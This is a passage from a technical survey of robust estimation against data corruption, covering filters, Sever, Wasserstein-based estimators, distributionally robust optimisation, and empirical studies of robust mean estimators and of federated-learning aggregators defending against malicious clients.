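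| Sum of squares, fourth moments | ε^(3/2) | ε is small | d²/ε² | 400 million |
| Polynomial-time methods for Gaussian inputs | ε² | ε is small | d²/ε² | 400 million |

The method of Adil and colleagues runs in nearly linear time for moderate K and ε. An earlier algorithm with the same error needed at least d²/ε³ points, or 8 billion in the example. But compared with methods that need d²/ε² points, their method reduces the number only modestly in the example, and at 1% corruption it needs fewer points only above 10,000 dimensions. With d²/ε² points, a defender can estimate the covariance robustly and rescale the inputs, after which the condition number no longer matters.

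Some dependence on K seems unavoidable with less data. Adil and colleagues prove that an efficient statistical query algorithm needs answers as accurate as those from roughly d² samples to improve on an excess loss of order εK. This bound is informative only when ε is at least about 1/log d. They also give evidence that, when εK is large, an efficient algorithm needs at least the smaller of dε²K² and ε²d² points to do much better than always predicting 0. The evidence comes from tests that compute low-degree polynomials of the data, a class that covers many known algorithms but not all.

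### Estimating the mean and covariance together

When deviations from the mean are hypercontractive, a defender can also estimate the mean and covariance matrix at once. Errors are measured after rescaling the data so that the true variance is 1 in every direction, so an error counts for more in directions where the data vary little.

A variance is an average of squared deviations, and the fourth moment limits how much those squares vary. Deletions therefore move the variance by a relative amount of order √ε. They move the mean by only ε^(3/4), the usual rate for a bounded fourth moment. With the half-space distance from mean estimation, Zhu and colleagues obtain

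error in the mean: κε̃^(3/4),  error in the covariance: κ²ε̃^(1/2),

up to constants, where ε̃ is of order ε + √(d/n). At 1% corruption with unlimited data, these rates are about 0.03 and 0.1 for κ = 1. The number of points needed grows in proportion to d, while an earlier sum-of-squares method by Kothari and Steurer needed about d² for the same rates.

Estimating the covariance also helps estimate the mean, because it removes most of the slack in the variance limit that kept the covariance filter's error in the mean at order √ε. The quasi-gradient filter of Zhu and colleagues reaches the same two rates in polynomial time, but only for data with certified fourth moments.

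### From averages of data to averages of gradients

Most machine-learning models have no formula for their best parameters, so training starts from some setting and repeatedly adjusts it to reduce the average loss on the data. Each example has a gradient, a vector that gives the rate at which the example's loss changes with each parameter. Gradient descent moves the parameters against the average of these gradients, and a defender can estimate that average with any robust mean estimator.

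If each robust estimate is within g of the true average gradient, training can continue until the true gradient's length is about g. If the average loss is also strongly convex, meaning it curves upwards at a rate of at least ξ in every direction, the excess loss at that point is at most about g²/(2ξ). When the gradients have variance at most σ² in every direction, g is of order σ√ε, so the excess loss is of order σ²ε/ξ.

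Resilience leads to the same conclusion for the projection. The difference in average loss between two parameter settings is the sum of the gradients along the line between them. So if deleting any small fraction of the data changes the average gradient by at most ρ everywhere on that line, it changes the difference in loss by at most ρ times the line's length. Zhu and colleagues use this to show that resilient gradients imply both conditions of generalized resilience. For parameters within distance R of the origin, the excess loss is at most 4Rρ, and strong convexity improves this bound to 3ρ²/ξ.

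### Sever

Running a filter at every training step is expensive. Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2018), in *Sever*, instead run it only after training has finished:

1. Train the model on the current data in the ordinary way.
2. Compute each example's gradient at the fitted parameters and subtract the average gradient.
3. Find the direction in which these gradients vary most.
4. Score each example by its squared gradient along that direction, remove some of the highest-scoring examples, and train again.

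The procedure stops when the variance of the gradients is small enough. Outliers can change the fit only if their gradients are large and point in a common direction, and such gradients stand out in step 3. Checking each example's loss would be less reliable, because coordinated outliers can pull the model towards themselves until it fits them better than the clean data.

Sever's guarantee assumes that, at every parameter setting, the clean gradients have variance at most σ² in every direction and the sample's average gradient is close to the population's. Under these assumptions, Sever ends at a point where the clean average gradient is of order σ√ε, plus whatever error ordinary training leaves. A small gradient implies a small excess loss when the loss is convex, but for other losses the proof guarantees only the small gradient.

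Diakonikolas and colleagues tested Sever on two real datasets with simple models. The regression task was to predict the activity of candidate drugs from 410 features, with 3,084 compounds for training and 1,000 for testing. They used ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large coefficients. The fit depends on the sum, over all data points, of each input times its response, so the attack added outliers whose products cancelled that sum and pushed all the coefficients towards zero.

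With outliers equal to 10% of the clean data, Sever's mean squared error was 1.42, compared with 1.23 on clean data. The alternatives, which included removing points with large losses, large gradients or unusual inputs, had errors between 1.51 and 2.33. Most of them did worse than no defence because they removed mainly good points. The outliers still raised Sever's error, by about two thirds as much as they raised the best alternative's. The attacks in this comparison were tuned against the alternatives, but Sever's error also stayed fairly small under attacks tuned against Sever.

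The classification task was to detect spam in Enron's emails, with 4,137 training messages and 5,116 features. The model was a support vector machine, which separates two classes with a flat boundary. With 1% outliers, the worst of 96 attacks raised Sever's error rate from 3% on clean data to 7.3%. The alternatives' worst error rates ranged from 13.4% to 20.5%.

With 3% outliers, Sever's worst error rate was 13.5%. Some outliers were on the correct side of the boundary after the first round of training. A support vector machine gives such points a loss of zero, so their gradients were zero and Sever couldn't detect them. They did harm only after Sever had removed the other outliers and the boundary had moved. A third round of filtering reduced the error to at most 7.4% on the six attacks that had caused this problem.

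These results are encouraging, but the theory does not cover them. The theorem for least squares requires on the order of d⁵/ε² points, and with 410 features, d⁵ alone exceeds 10¹³. The experimenters also gave Sever the expected number of outliers and chose the penalty using clean data, which a real defender could not do.

### Data that depend on their own past

All of these guarantees assume that the clean points are independent draws, which rules out measurements of a machine or an economy over time, because each state depends on the one before. *RobustLDS* (Ruwanpathirana and Tyagi, October 2026) studies linear dynamical systems, in which the next state is a fixed matrix A times the current state plus Gaussian noise. The defender sees a single run of T states, s of which an attacker has corrupted, and aims to recover A.

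A corrupted state spoils both the equation that predicts it and the one that uses it to predict the next state. Ruwanpathirana and Tyagi discard pairs of neighbouring states with very large entries. They then fit A together with a correction for each remaining pair, and penalise the corrections so that most of them are zero. They don't use a filter like Sever's, because the arguments that justify it fail when the points depend on each other.

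For states with m coordinates and a matrix A with k non-zero entries, the squared error summed over all entries of A is of order k/T + ms/T, ignoring logarithms. If the attacker corrupts a fixed fraction ε of the run, so that s = εT, the last term is mε and doesn't shrink as the run gets longer. Ruwanpathirana and Tyagi expect the best possible term to be of order (s/T)², as it is for independent data.

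The attacker in this theorem is weaker than the adaptive one, because they must choose which times to corrupt without seeing the data. The system must also be stable, meaning that the effect of a disturbance dies out. Several of the proposed methods clearly beat ordinary least squares in simulations where up to 10% of the states had large random errors. These simulations had 50 coordinates, 150 non-zero entries and up to 800 time steps, whereas the theorem requires a run longer than about k², which is 22,500 steps here.

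### Why deep networks are harder

Sever's theorem formally covers neural networks because it doesn't require a convex loss, but its guarantee is less useful for them. The guarantee is a point with a small average gradient, which may be a poor solution that no small change improves. It may also be a model that does well on clean data but misbehaves on inputs that clean data never contain, as a backdoored model does.

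A large network can also fit every training example, including the poisoned ones. All the gradients are then close to zero, so the filter can't use them to identify the poisoned examples. The hidden outliers in the spam experiment posed the same problem, but here further rounds of filtering don't solve it if the network fits the remaining outliers each time. Filtering earlier in training might help, but it would take more computation.

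The method is also hard to scale to large models. For a model with a billion parameters, one example's gradient takes up 4 gigabytes at standard precision, so the gradients of a million examples would fill 4 petabytes. A defender can find the top direction without storing them, but every step of the power method then takes another pass through the data. The theory also requires a number of examples at least proportional to d/ε, which is 100 billion at 1% corruption. Fewer may be enough if the gradients vary mainly in a few directions, since the effective rank would then be far below a billion.

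The error bound is weaker when gradients vary mainly in a few directions, because the filter uses one variance limit for all directions. Suppose the clean gradients have variance 100 in one direction and 1 in the others. The limit must be at least 100, so an attacker who controls 1% of the data can shift the average gradient by about 1 in a low-variance direction, compared with 0.1 if the variance were 1 everywhere.

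Diakonikolas and colleagues reported that the variance of the gradients appeared to be small enough on their datasets. They also said that real data often have a few directions of large variance, and called for measurements on a wider range of datasets. Their experiments did not include neural networks, so the results don't show whether the variance is small enough for those models.

To get around the problem, they also suggested training a network on data known to be clean, using it to turn each new example into a short list of features, and applying Sever to a simple model trained on those features. This restores a convex loss and a manageable number of dimensions. Sever then protects only the simple model, so the defender still needs enough clean data to train the network that produces the features.

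## What if every data point has been changed slightly?

Under total variation distance, a whole dataset can count as corrupted when a faulty sensor shifts every row a little. The half-space distance stays small under small shifts when the data are spread smoothly, but not when many values coincide. If 30% of the true readings are exactly 20 degrees and the sensor reads 0.01 too low, that 30% drops out of the share of readings that are at least 20 degrees.

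The Wasserstein distance (W1) between two distributions is the smallest average distance that mass must move to turn one into the other. The average is 0.01 if every point moves by 0.01, and also if 1% of the points move by 1 and the rest stay in place. Under W1 corruption, the attacker can move the distribution by a W1 distance of at most ε, where ε is now a distance in the units of the data instead of a fraction.

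As Zhu and colleagues point out, the sample mean is already a good estimate in this setting, because shifts of average size ε can't move it by more than ε. No estimator can guarantee a smaller error, since the attacker may have shifted all the data by ε in any direction.

The second moment in a direction v, which is the average of (v · X)², is harder to estimate. An attacker can use the whole budget to move one of the n points by nε, which adds about nε² to the second moment. With ε = 0.01, this adds about 1 for 10,000 points and 100 for a million points, so the plain average of squares gets worse as the dataset grows.

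### Friendly perturbations

The proof for TV used the fact that deleting a small part of each of two nearby distributions can leave the same distribution. An attacker who only shifts points deletes nothing, so Zhu and colleagues needed another kind of harmless change. They noticed that deleting points has the same effect on the mean as moving them to the mean of the rest. In the earlier income example, removing the person who earns 10 million gives the same average as cutting that person's income to 50,000.

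This suggests a definition that works for W1 too. Choose a function f that turns each data point into a number, such as (v · x)². A distribution r is a friendly perturbation of p, with cost η, if we can turn p into r under two conditions:

- The mass travels an average distance of at most η.
- The value of f at each point moves towards the average of f under r, and never past it.

Any two distributions p and q within W1 distance η have a friendly perturbation in common. To construct it, pair the points of p with those of q according to the cheapest way of moving the mass, and pick a level m. Each pair then contributes one point:

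1. If f is above m at both ends, take the end where f is lower.
2. If f is below m at both ends, take the end where f is higher.
3. Otherwise, take a point on the line between the two ends where f equals m.

For some value of m, the average of f over the chosen points equals m. With that m, the chosen points form a friendly perturbation of both p and q.

The rest of the proof carries over. Let M contain only distributions for which, for every direction v, no friendly perturbation of cost 2ε changes the average of f by more than ρ. The distribution that the projection returns and the clean distribution are at most 2ε apart, so their second moments differ by at most 2ρ in every direction.

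### How large the error is

Suppose the clean data have a fourth moment of at most σ⁴ in every direction. The cheapest way to lower the second moment is to bring in the farthest points. Moving a fraction a of the mass from distance L to the centre costs aL and lowers the second moment by aL², so each unit of cost achieves more when L is large. But the fourth-moment limit requires aL⁴ ≤ σ⁴. With a budget of aL = ε, the largest possible L is (σ⁴/ε)^(1/3), and the second moment falls by

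εL = σ^(4/3)ε^(2/3).

With σ = 1 and ε = 0.01, this means moving 0.2% of the mass from a distance of 4.6, which lowers the second moment by 0.046. Zhu and colleagues prove that the projection's error is of this order and that no estimator can improve on it by more than a constant factor. If only the third moment is bounded, the error is of order σ^(3/2)√ε.

The error also never exceeds order σ², no matter how large ε is, because the fourth-moment limit keeps the second moment below σ². Under TV, by contrast, estimators break down once the attacker controls half the data.

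Regression needs a further assumption. Suppose X is a standard Gaussian and Y is exactly θX, and an attacker shrinks every input by 1%. The inputs move by only 0.008 on average, but the data now fit a slope of θ/0.99. On clean data, that slope has a mean squared error of about 0.0001θ², which is negligible for θ = 1 and about 100 for θ = 1,000. Zhu and colleagues therefore assume that the coefficients have length at most some R ≥ 1. If the inputs and the residual together have fourth moments of at most σ⁴ in every direction, the corruption adds at most order

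R²(σ^(4/3)(Rε)^(2/3) + (Rε)²)

to the mean squared error. With σ = 1 and ε = 0.01, raising R from 1 to 10 makes this bound almost 500 times as large.

### A weaker distance for finite samples

W1 also causes trouble with finite samples, though less than TV does. The mass of a continuous distribution has to travel across the gaps between sample points to reach them. In d dimensions, the W1 distance between the distribution and a sample of n points therefore shrinks only like n^(−1/d). Halving it takes 2^d times as much data, or about 1,000 times as much in 10 dimensions and 10^30 times in 100.

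Zhu and colleagues again weaken the distance. An equivalent definition of W1 is the largest difference between the averages of a function under the two distributions, over all functions whose slope never exceeds 1. The weaker version allows only linear functions and hinges of the form max(0, v · x − a), which are flat up to a threshold and then rise in a straight line. Under the fourth-moment assumption, the sampling error in this distance is of order

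σ√(d/n) + σ/n^(3/8).

With 1,000 dimensions and 400,000 points, that is about 0.06σ, ignoring constants.

Hinges are enough because any convex function of one variable, including the square, is a weighted combination of linear functions and hinges. If two distributions are within ε in the weaker distance, friendly perturbations of cost at most 7ε make their second moments meet or cross. This step replaces the tail trimming used under TV, and the error rate stays the same up to constants.

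Computing the projection is harder. One version moves the data points as little as possible to make their fourth moment at most 2σ⁴ in every direction, but checking that condition is the same higher-moment problem as before. If the clean data have sum-of-squares certificates for their fourth moments, semidefinite programming can solve a relaxed version. The resulting algorithm was the first efficient one for W1 corruption, but it needs on the order of (d log d)² points, or about 48 million in 1,000 dimensions.

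### Leaving some mass unmatched

W1 is a poor measure of corruption when an attacker replaces points outright. If 1% of the data end up 10,000 units away, W1 is 100, although 99% of the data are intact. Partial optimal transport avoids this by leaving a fraction ε of each distribution unmatched and moving the rest the smallest possible average distance. With ε = 1%, the distance in this example is zero.

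In *Robust Estimation under the Wasserstein Distance*, Nietert, Cummings and Goldfeld (2024) use this partial distance to recover a whole distribution, not just its mean, when an attacker has replaced a fraction ε of the data. They prove that the partial distance equals the smallest W1 distance achievable after replacing a fraction ε of either distribution. It also satisfies a version of the triangle inequality in which the unmatched fractions add, so the usual proof for projection still works.

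Their estimator is the member of the well-behaved set nearest to the data in partial distance. If the clean variance is at most σ² in every direction, the W1 distance between this estimate and the truth is of order σ√(dε), plus the sampling error. For sub-Gaussian data, the first term falls to σε√(d + log(1/ε)). With 100 dimensions and 5% corruption, these terms are about 2.2σ and 0.5σ, ignoring constants. No estimator can improve on either by more than a constant factor. The bounds depend on the dimension because errors in all directions count towards W1. The sampling error is again of order n^(−1/d), and using a weaker distance can't remove it here, because the estimate's error is now measured in W1.

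The partial distance also has a formula that suits neural networks. For each function with slope at most 1, take the difference between its averages under the two distributions and subtract a penalty of 2ε times its largest absolute value. The partial distance is the largest result. The penalty makes the best function level off near distant outliers instead of continuing to rise towards them.

A Wasserstein GAN is a generative adversarial network trained to minimise W1. A one-line change to the training objective makes it robust. Nietert and colleagues trained standard and modified versions on a mix of 80% handwritten digits and 20% random noise, and on another of 80% photographs of faces and 20% digits. The modified models produced mostly clean images, while the standard ones also reproduced the contamination.

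They also compared methods on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, with 5% random noise added. They measured the results by Fréchet inception distance, which compares generated images with clean ones. Lower scores are better. After 100,000 batches, the robust model scored 18.9, against 31.4 for the same model without the change. A 2020 method by Balaji and colleagues, also described in *Wasserstein Filtering* (2026), scored 30.4. It penalises changes to the weights of the data by their χ² divergence. A third robust method scored 40.8, though Nietert and colleagues attribute part of the gap to its different network architecture.

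The theory doesn't explain these results. It assumes that the well-behaved set excludes badly contaminated distributions, but a flexible generator can produce the contaminated distribution as easily as the clean one, so both minimise the training objective. The way the networks train seems to favour the clean one, and Nietert and colleagues leave open why.

### Attackers who replace some points and shift the rest

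Suppose an attacker shifts the data by an average distance w and then replaces a fraction ε of the points. When estimating the mean, the sample mean can handle the shifts alone, and the covariance filter can handle the replacements alone. Combining them causes a new problem because the filter relies on small variance, which the shifts can destroy. For example, with 10,000 points and w = 0.1, an attacker can move two points by 500 in opposite directions. The mean doesn't change, but the variance along that line rises by about 50.

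The defender can treat the few points that moved far as additional outliers. If the average shift is at most w, at most a fraction ε of the points can have moved farther than w/ε. The squared shifts of the remaining points average at most (w/ε) × w = w²/ε. A filter that tolerates this much extra variance can make an additional error of about √ε × √(w²/ε) = w. If the clean variance is at most 1 in every direction, the total error in the mean is of order √ε + w.

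*Robust Distribution Learning with Local and Global Adversarial Corruptions* (Nietert, Goldfeld and Shafiee, 2024) extends this to whole distributions. Its estimator deletes a small fraction of the data so that the rest is as close as possible in W2 to some distribution with bounded variance. W2 is like W1 but uses the root-mean-square distance travelled instead of the average. Finding the exact minimum is intractable, so the estimator replaces the squared W2 distance with the total excess variance, which is calculated by subtracting the bound from the variance along each principal direction and adding up the positive results.

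The resulting algorithm is a filter that handles all directions with excessive variance at once. It scores points by their squared distance from the mean within those directions and randomly removes some of the highest-scoring ones. The published constants were chosen for the proof and are too loose for practical use. The variance limit is 2,500 times the largest clean variance. In the running example, the cluster raises the variance to only about 900, so the algorithm would return the data unchanged.

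The guarantee covers every low-dimensional view of the data. For any k directions, the W1 distance between the estimated and true distributions along those directions is at most of order

√(kε) + w + sampling error.

The sampling error falls as n^(−1/2) for k up to 2 and as n^(−1/k) for larger k, apart from factors that depend on d and k. A defender who needs only a few directions at a time therefore avoids the n^(−1/d) rate.

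### Better accuracy against a stronger attacker

The √ε term is the best possible when the defender assumes only bounded variance, but a smaller term is possible for Gaussian data. Nietert and colleagues asked whether an efficient algorithm could estimate the mean of a Gaussian with variance 1 in every direction to within about ε + w, and suspected that this might be computationally hard.

Later that year, Pittas and Pensia (2024), in *Optimal Robust Estimation under Local and Global Corruptions*, proved that existing algorithms already do this. After the shifts, most of the clean points still have nearly the right mean and variance, so any algorithm that relies only on those properties still works once the defender loosens one parameter. The error is of order ε√(log(1/ε)) + w, plus the usual sampling error of √(d/n). With ε = 0.01 and w = 0.02, the first two terms add up to about 0.04, compared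 with 0.12 for √ε + w. The proof requires ε to be below some small constant.

The result also holds against a stronger attacker, who must keep the average shift along each direction below w but can make the average total length of the shifts larger than w. Suppose the attacker adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.1 to every coordinate of every point. In 10,000 dimensions, each point moves by about 10, but the average movement along any one direction is about 0.08. The earlier bound on the error would be of order 10 here, while the new one is of order 0.08.

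The stronger attacker makes the proof harder. A defender could handle any one direction by dropping the points that moved farthest along it, but another direction might require dropping different points. Pittas and Pensia prove that a single small set of deletions works for all directions. As in the tractable projection, they replace subsets with weights. Choosing the deletions and choosing the direction then become moves in a game where the order of play doesn't matter, so they only need to show that good weights exist for each of the adversary's choices.

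Researchers have since applied the same ideas to comparisons between datasets. *Estimation of Stochastic Optimal Transport Maps* (2025) uses the combined corruption model when learning a rule that transforms one distribution into another. The error depends on √w instead of w, so small shifts cause larger errors. *Robust Alignment via Partial Gromov-Wasserstein Distances* (2025) considers two datasets with unrelated coordinates, which can be matched only by comparing the distances within each. With unlimited data, leaving a fraction ε of each dataset unmatched gives the best possible worst-case error.

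### Distributionally robust optimisation

Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) also considers all distributions within some distance of the data, but it chooses the parameter with the smallest worst-case loss over them. This is useful when a model will be used on data that differs somewhat from its training data. DRO doesn't estimate the clean distribution, and in its standard form it has no well-behaved set.

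As Zhu and colleagues explain, this usually increases the influence of outliers. Under TV, the worst-case loss can be infinite, as it was for the unrestricted rule discussed earlier. Other distances avoid the infinity but not the outliers. For example, suppose a defender uses DRO to estimate a mean, with squared error as the loss and all distributions within W2 distance r of the data. The worst-case loss of a candidate θ is

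(√(average squared distance from θ to the data) + r)².

The sample mean minimises this for every r. In the running example, DRO would therefore return the sample mean, with its error of 10.

DRO does resist outliers if it is restricted to distributions in the well-behaved set. With unlimited data, this restricted version is the optimal rule described earlier. The projection approximately solves the restricted problem because its loss on each of those distributions is at most the modulus of continuity.

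A defender can also combine the two methods, as Nietert and colleagues do by cleaning the data with their filter and then applying DRO around the result. DRO with W1 normally needs a radius large enough to include the true distribution, which is of order n^(−1/d) even without an attacker. They prove that a much smaller radius is enough if the loss depends on only k linear combinations of the data, because moving the data in other directions can't change the loss. This radius has to cover only the filter's remaining error, of order √(kε) + w, and the k-dimensional sampling error. For regression with one response, k is 1. With a million points in 10 dimensions, n^(−1/10) is 0.25, while √(d/n) is about 0.003. If the best parameter's loss has slope at most S, the excess loss is at most 2S times the radius.

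## How well do the estimators perform in experiments?

The guarantees so far cover the worst possible attack and often leave out constants, so a defender can't use them to predict the error on a particular dataset. Experiments measure that error directly, but only for the attacks tested.

The first tests after the 2016 breakthroughs were encouraging. In *Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical*, Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2017) ran the filter on Gaussian data with 10% corruption in 100 to 400 dimensions. Its error almost matched that of the mean of the clean points, while the errors of pruning and the geometric median grew with the dimension. The filter needed tuning first, because a direct implementation of the 2016 algorithm often removed no outliers. The experiments also used 1,000 points per dimension, far more than are available in many applications. For example,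 a language model may represent a word by 768 numbers, and a defender may have only a few hundred examples of the word.

### One point per dimension

*Robust High-Dimensional Mean Estimation With Low Data Size, an Empirical Study* (Anderson and Phillips, 2025) tests the estimators on scarce data. Its standard setting has 500 points in 500 dimensions with 10% corruption. Starting from this setting, Anderson and Phillips varied the number of points from 20 to 5,020, the dimension from 20 to 1,020 and the corruption level up to 45%. They averaged five runs for each setting.

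The experiments compared the sample mean with two groups of methods. The simple methods were the coordinate-wise median and trimmed mean, the geometric median, median-of-means, and a rule based on work by Lee and Valiant that drops the points farthest from a first guess. The newer methods were the filter, the algorithm of Lai and colleagues, gradient descent on the weights, a method that solves a series of semidefinite programs, and quantum entropy scoring.

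The attacks included one or two tight clusters hidden in the shell where the clean points lie, outliers spread evenly through a box, and clusters 10 or 20 times farther out than the shell. Another attack, taken from the 2017 tests, mixed subtle outliers with a few that had one very large coordinate. The last attack only removed the most extreme clean points in one direction.

The table shows average errors on 500-dimensional Gaussian data with variance 1 in every direction and a simple form of 10% corruption. Anderson and Phillips plotted the error of the clean points' mean without listing its values, so its row gives the theoretical value, √(500/450) for 500 points and √(500/180) for 200.

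| Method | Error, 500 points | Error, 200 points | Seconds, 500 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample mean | 2.47 | 2.74 | 0.0002 |
| Mean of the clean points | 1.05 | 1.67 | – |
| Filter, usual threshold | 13.49 | 17.06 | 0.48 |
| Filter, corrected threshold | 1.07 | 1.69 | 0.20 |
| Quantum entropy scoring, usual threshold | 20.81 | 20.88 | 2.70 |
| Quantum entropy scoring, corrected threshold | 1.04 | 1.70 | 0.71 |
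| Algorithm of Lai and colleagues | 1.14 | 1.76 | 0.81 |
| Gradient descent on the weights | 1.08 | 1.68 | 82 |
| Semidefinite programs, usual threshold | 1.62 | 5.62 | 1,077 |
| Semidefinite programs, corrected threshold | 1.17 | 1.67 | 1,183 |

With the corrected threshold, the filter and quantum entropy scoring remove nearly all the error caused by the attack. The remaining error is ordinary sampling error, which is large because there are so few points.

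### Why the usual threshold fails

With the usual threshold, both methods do far worse than no defence. The filter stops when the largest variance in any direction falls below the threshold. In the standard implementation this is 1 + 3ε ln(1/ε), or 1.69 when the corruption rate ε is 10%. This threshold is reasonable when the data have many more points than dimensions, because the variance of a clean sample is then close to 1 in every direction.

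With few points, some directions have a large variance by chance. In a clean Gaussian sample of n points in d dimensions, the largest variance is about (1 + √(d/n))², which is 4 when n = d. Removing outliers can't bring the largest variance below 1.69, so the filter goes on to remove clean points. The chance variance grows as the sample shrinks, so the filter continues until hardly any points are left. An error of 20.8 is about what a defender would get by reporting one or two data points chosen at random.

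Anderson and Phillips replaced the threshold with

(1 + √(d/n) + t/√n)²,

and set t = 10 so that a clean Gaussian sample almost always passes. For 500 points in 500 dimensions, the new threshold is about 6. The extra terms vanish when n is much larger than d, which is why earlier tests didn't reveal the problem. At 10% corruption, the usual threshold is safe only with more than about 11 points per dimension, and at 1% corruption it takes more than 220.

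A higher threshold also lets an attacker move the mean further without being detected. Ignoring sampling noise, a cluster with 10% of the data at distance 7.5 raises the variance in its direction from 1 to 6 and moves the mean by 0.75. In 500 dimensions, the outliers added in these tests were farther away than that, so the errors in the table don't show the effect of this kind of attack.

### Quantum entropy scoring

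The faster algorithms described earlier use a score that covers all high-variance directions at once. The score weights the directions to maximise the average variance plus an entropy bonus for spreading the weight over many directions. Dong, Hopkins and Li call this quantum entropy scoring because physicists use the same entropy for quantum states.

In each round, the version that Anderson and Phillips tested removes the highest-scoring points, up to half the expected corruption level, and then recomputes the directions. It was the most consistent method in their study. On Gaussian data, it beat the corrected filter by too little to matter. It did much better than the filter on most of the real data, but the filter consistently did better on synthetic data with very heavy tails.

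### Results by type of attack

The ranking was similar for most attacks that added points. The corrected filter, quantum entropy scoring and gradient descent nearly matched the clean points' mean, and the algorithm of Lai and colleagues did slightly worse. When the outliers were hidden in the shell, most of the simple methods did about as badly as the sample mean, and worse than it at high corruption levels. When the clean variance was 1 in every direction, dropping the farthest points worked well only against outliers that were far away. When it was 25, the same rule also nearly matched the clean points' mean against some of the hidden outliers.

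Median-of-means did surprisingly well, coming close to the mean of the clean points when data were plentiful and corruption was low. The theory doesn't explain this. With 500 points, 10% corruption and the study's 10 blocks, a random split puts about five outliers in each block. If the outliers come from a cluster in the shell, they shift every block average by about 2.2, and the median moves with them. The result would make sense if the outliers were adjacent in the dataset and the blocks followed that order, since only one or two blocks would then contain outliers. In that case, the result would not carry over to an attacker who scatters the outliers.

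No method did better than the sample mean when the attacker only removed points, but this kind of attack can do little damage. Deleting the most extreme 10% of a Gaussian on one side moves its mean by about 0.2, compared with a sampling error of about 1 in the standard setting.

Very high corruption is harder to handle. In their November 2026 simulations, Oliveira and colleagues compared four reweighting methods on data with outliers concentrated along coordinate axes. At 40% corruption, above the one-third limit in their theory, only the variant that measures each step by how far it moves the weighted mean had a lower average error than the sample mean.

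### The cost when nobody attacks

On clean Gaussian data, Anderson and Phillips found no method that noticeably beat the sample mean, which is the best estimate in that case. The newer methods were almost as accurate. The coordinate-wise median and median-of-means were slightly worse than the sample mean, and more so in high dimensions. The trimmed mean and the rule that drops far points got worse as the expected corruption level rose, because they always discard that share of the data.

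The newer methods take more computing time. On a laptop, the corrected filter took about 1,000 times as long as the sample mean, but still only a fifth of a second. Gradient descent took over a minute and the semidefinite programs about 20 minutes, with no gain in accuracy.

Step sizes also affect the running time. Oliveira and colleagues found that with the step sizes from their theory, three of their four methods were still far from finished after 1,000 rounds. With larger steps that the theory doesn't cover, the two best methods reduced the error to between 0.17 and 0.25 within ten rounds. The other two needed about 100 rounds to reach similar errors.

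### Guessing the corruption level wrongly

Most of these methods require an estimate of the corruption level. Anderson and Phillips fixed the true level at 20% and varied the estimate from 1% to 46%. This made almost no difference to the results of the corrected filter or quantum entropy scoring. With a low estimate, quantum entropy scoring removes fewer points per round but runs for more rounds, because a variance threshold determines when it stops.

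Gradient descent did worse when the guessed fraction of outliers was too low, because the guess limits how much weight the method can remove from them. Guessing too high did not hurt its performance. A defender who is unsure of the fraction is therefore safer guessing high with these methods.

### When the covariance is unknown

The threshold assumes that the clean data have variance 1 in every direction. When the variance was unknown, Anderson and Phillips divided the data by the square root of their average variance across coordinates. This worked well when the variance was the same in every direction, although the filter's error didn't always approach that of the clean points' mean as they added data.

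Overestimating the variance makes the filter too lenient, but underestimating it is worse because even the clean data can then stay above the threshold, and the filter keeps removing points. Anderson and Phillips also tried a robust variance estimate from Lai and colleagues, but it was often too low and made the filter and quantum entropy scoring fail badly.

Rescaling doesn't even out variances that differ between directions. In one test, the clean variances fell evenly from 25 to 0.1 across the coordinates, with an average of about 12.5. After rescaling, the largest was about 2. With 5,000 points in 500 dimensions, the threshold is about 2.1, and chance variation can push the largest variance of clean data above it. This may be why the filter again failed to improve steadily with more data in some of these tests. Quantum entropy scoring used the same rescaling and still nearly matched the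 clean points' mean.

### When the clean data are not Gaussian

The best methods performed as well when the clean points came from a moderately non-Gaussian distribution (Laplace or Poisson) as when they came from a Gaussian. When the clean points came from a much heavier-tailed distribution (Student's t with three degrees of freedom), the newer methods were more accurate than the sample mean of the clean points. The sample mean is a poor estimator for such data because a few extreme but genuine points move it a lot.

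The estimators performed worse when the clean data formed separate clusters. Anderson and Phillips mixed three equally large Gaussian clusters whose centres lie on a line, and put the outliers in a fourth cluster farther along it. In 500 dimensions, the clean variance along that line is about 334, so the clean data would fail any reasonable variance threshold. The filter, gradient descent and the algorithm of Lai and colleagues became much less accurate as corruption increased, possibly because they removed one of the genuine clusters. The errors of quantum entropy scoring were erratic.

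### Embeddings from language and image models

An embedding is the list of numbers a neural network uses to represent a word or an image. Anderson and Phillips had ChatGPT write 400 sentences in which "field" means farmland and 400 in which it means an area of study. They took the embeddings of "field" from four language models, whose embeddings have 384 to 768 dimensions. The task was to estimate the mean of the farmland embeddings from a sample of 400, up to 45% of which came from the other meaning.

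Quantum entropy scoring almost matched the mean of the clean embeddings for all four models. The corrected filter failed badly, even though it had nearly tied with quantum entropy scoring on Gaussian data. It also did worse than the sample mean when all the embeddings had the same meaning, so it was removing useful data even without an attack.

The success of quantum entropy scoring depended on an extra rule that stops it once it has removed twice the expected share of outliers. Without this rule, it too did worse than the sample mean on uncorrupted embeddings. Like the cap on weights in the tractable projection, the rule limits how much data the defender can discard. It also makes the guess of the corruption level matter again, because a low guess stops the method too early.

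Tests with photographs gave similar results. Cat photographs were the clean data and dog photographs were the outliers, and four image models converted them into embeddings with 512 to 2,048 dimensions. The estimate from quantum entropy scoring was again close to the clean mean. The filter failed even with 5,000 points in 512 dimensions, so a shortage of points does not fully explain its failure on real data.

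The results were weaker for an older kind of word embedding, which gives each word the same numbers in every sentence. On 100 pleasant and unpleasant words, quantum entropy scoring was the best method in 200 and 300 dimensions but didn't get close to the clean mean. In 50 and 100 dimensions, other methods beat it.

These outliers were natural data from another category. Nobody designed them to evade the defence, so the tests simulate mislabelling more closely than a deliberate attack.

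### Averaging updates in federated learning

In federated learning, many clients train a shared model on their own data and send only their updates to a server, which averages them. A malicious client can send any update, so the server has to estimate a mean from corrupted data, with one point per client and one dimension per model parameter.

Lee, Kolluri and colleagues (2025) tested RandEigen, a version of the filter, on this problem in *A Practical and Secure Byzantine Robust Aggregator*. In the image tests, 100 clients trained a small network with about 260,000 parameters for 100 steps. In the language tests, 20 clients fine-tuned BERT, a language model with about 130 million parameters, to classify sentences as positive or negative. Up to 20% of the clients were malicious in the main tests.

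The full covariance matrix is far too large to compute for such models, so earlier implementations of the filter split each update into pieces of 1,000 parameters and filtered each piece separately. An attack called HiDRA exploits this by keeping the variance just below the threshold in every piece. The errors in different pieces are at right angles, so by Pythagoras, the total error across 260 pieces is about 16 times the error in one.

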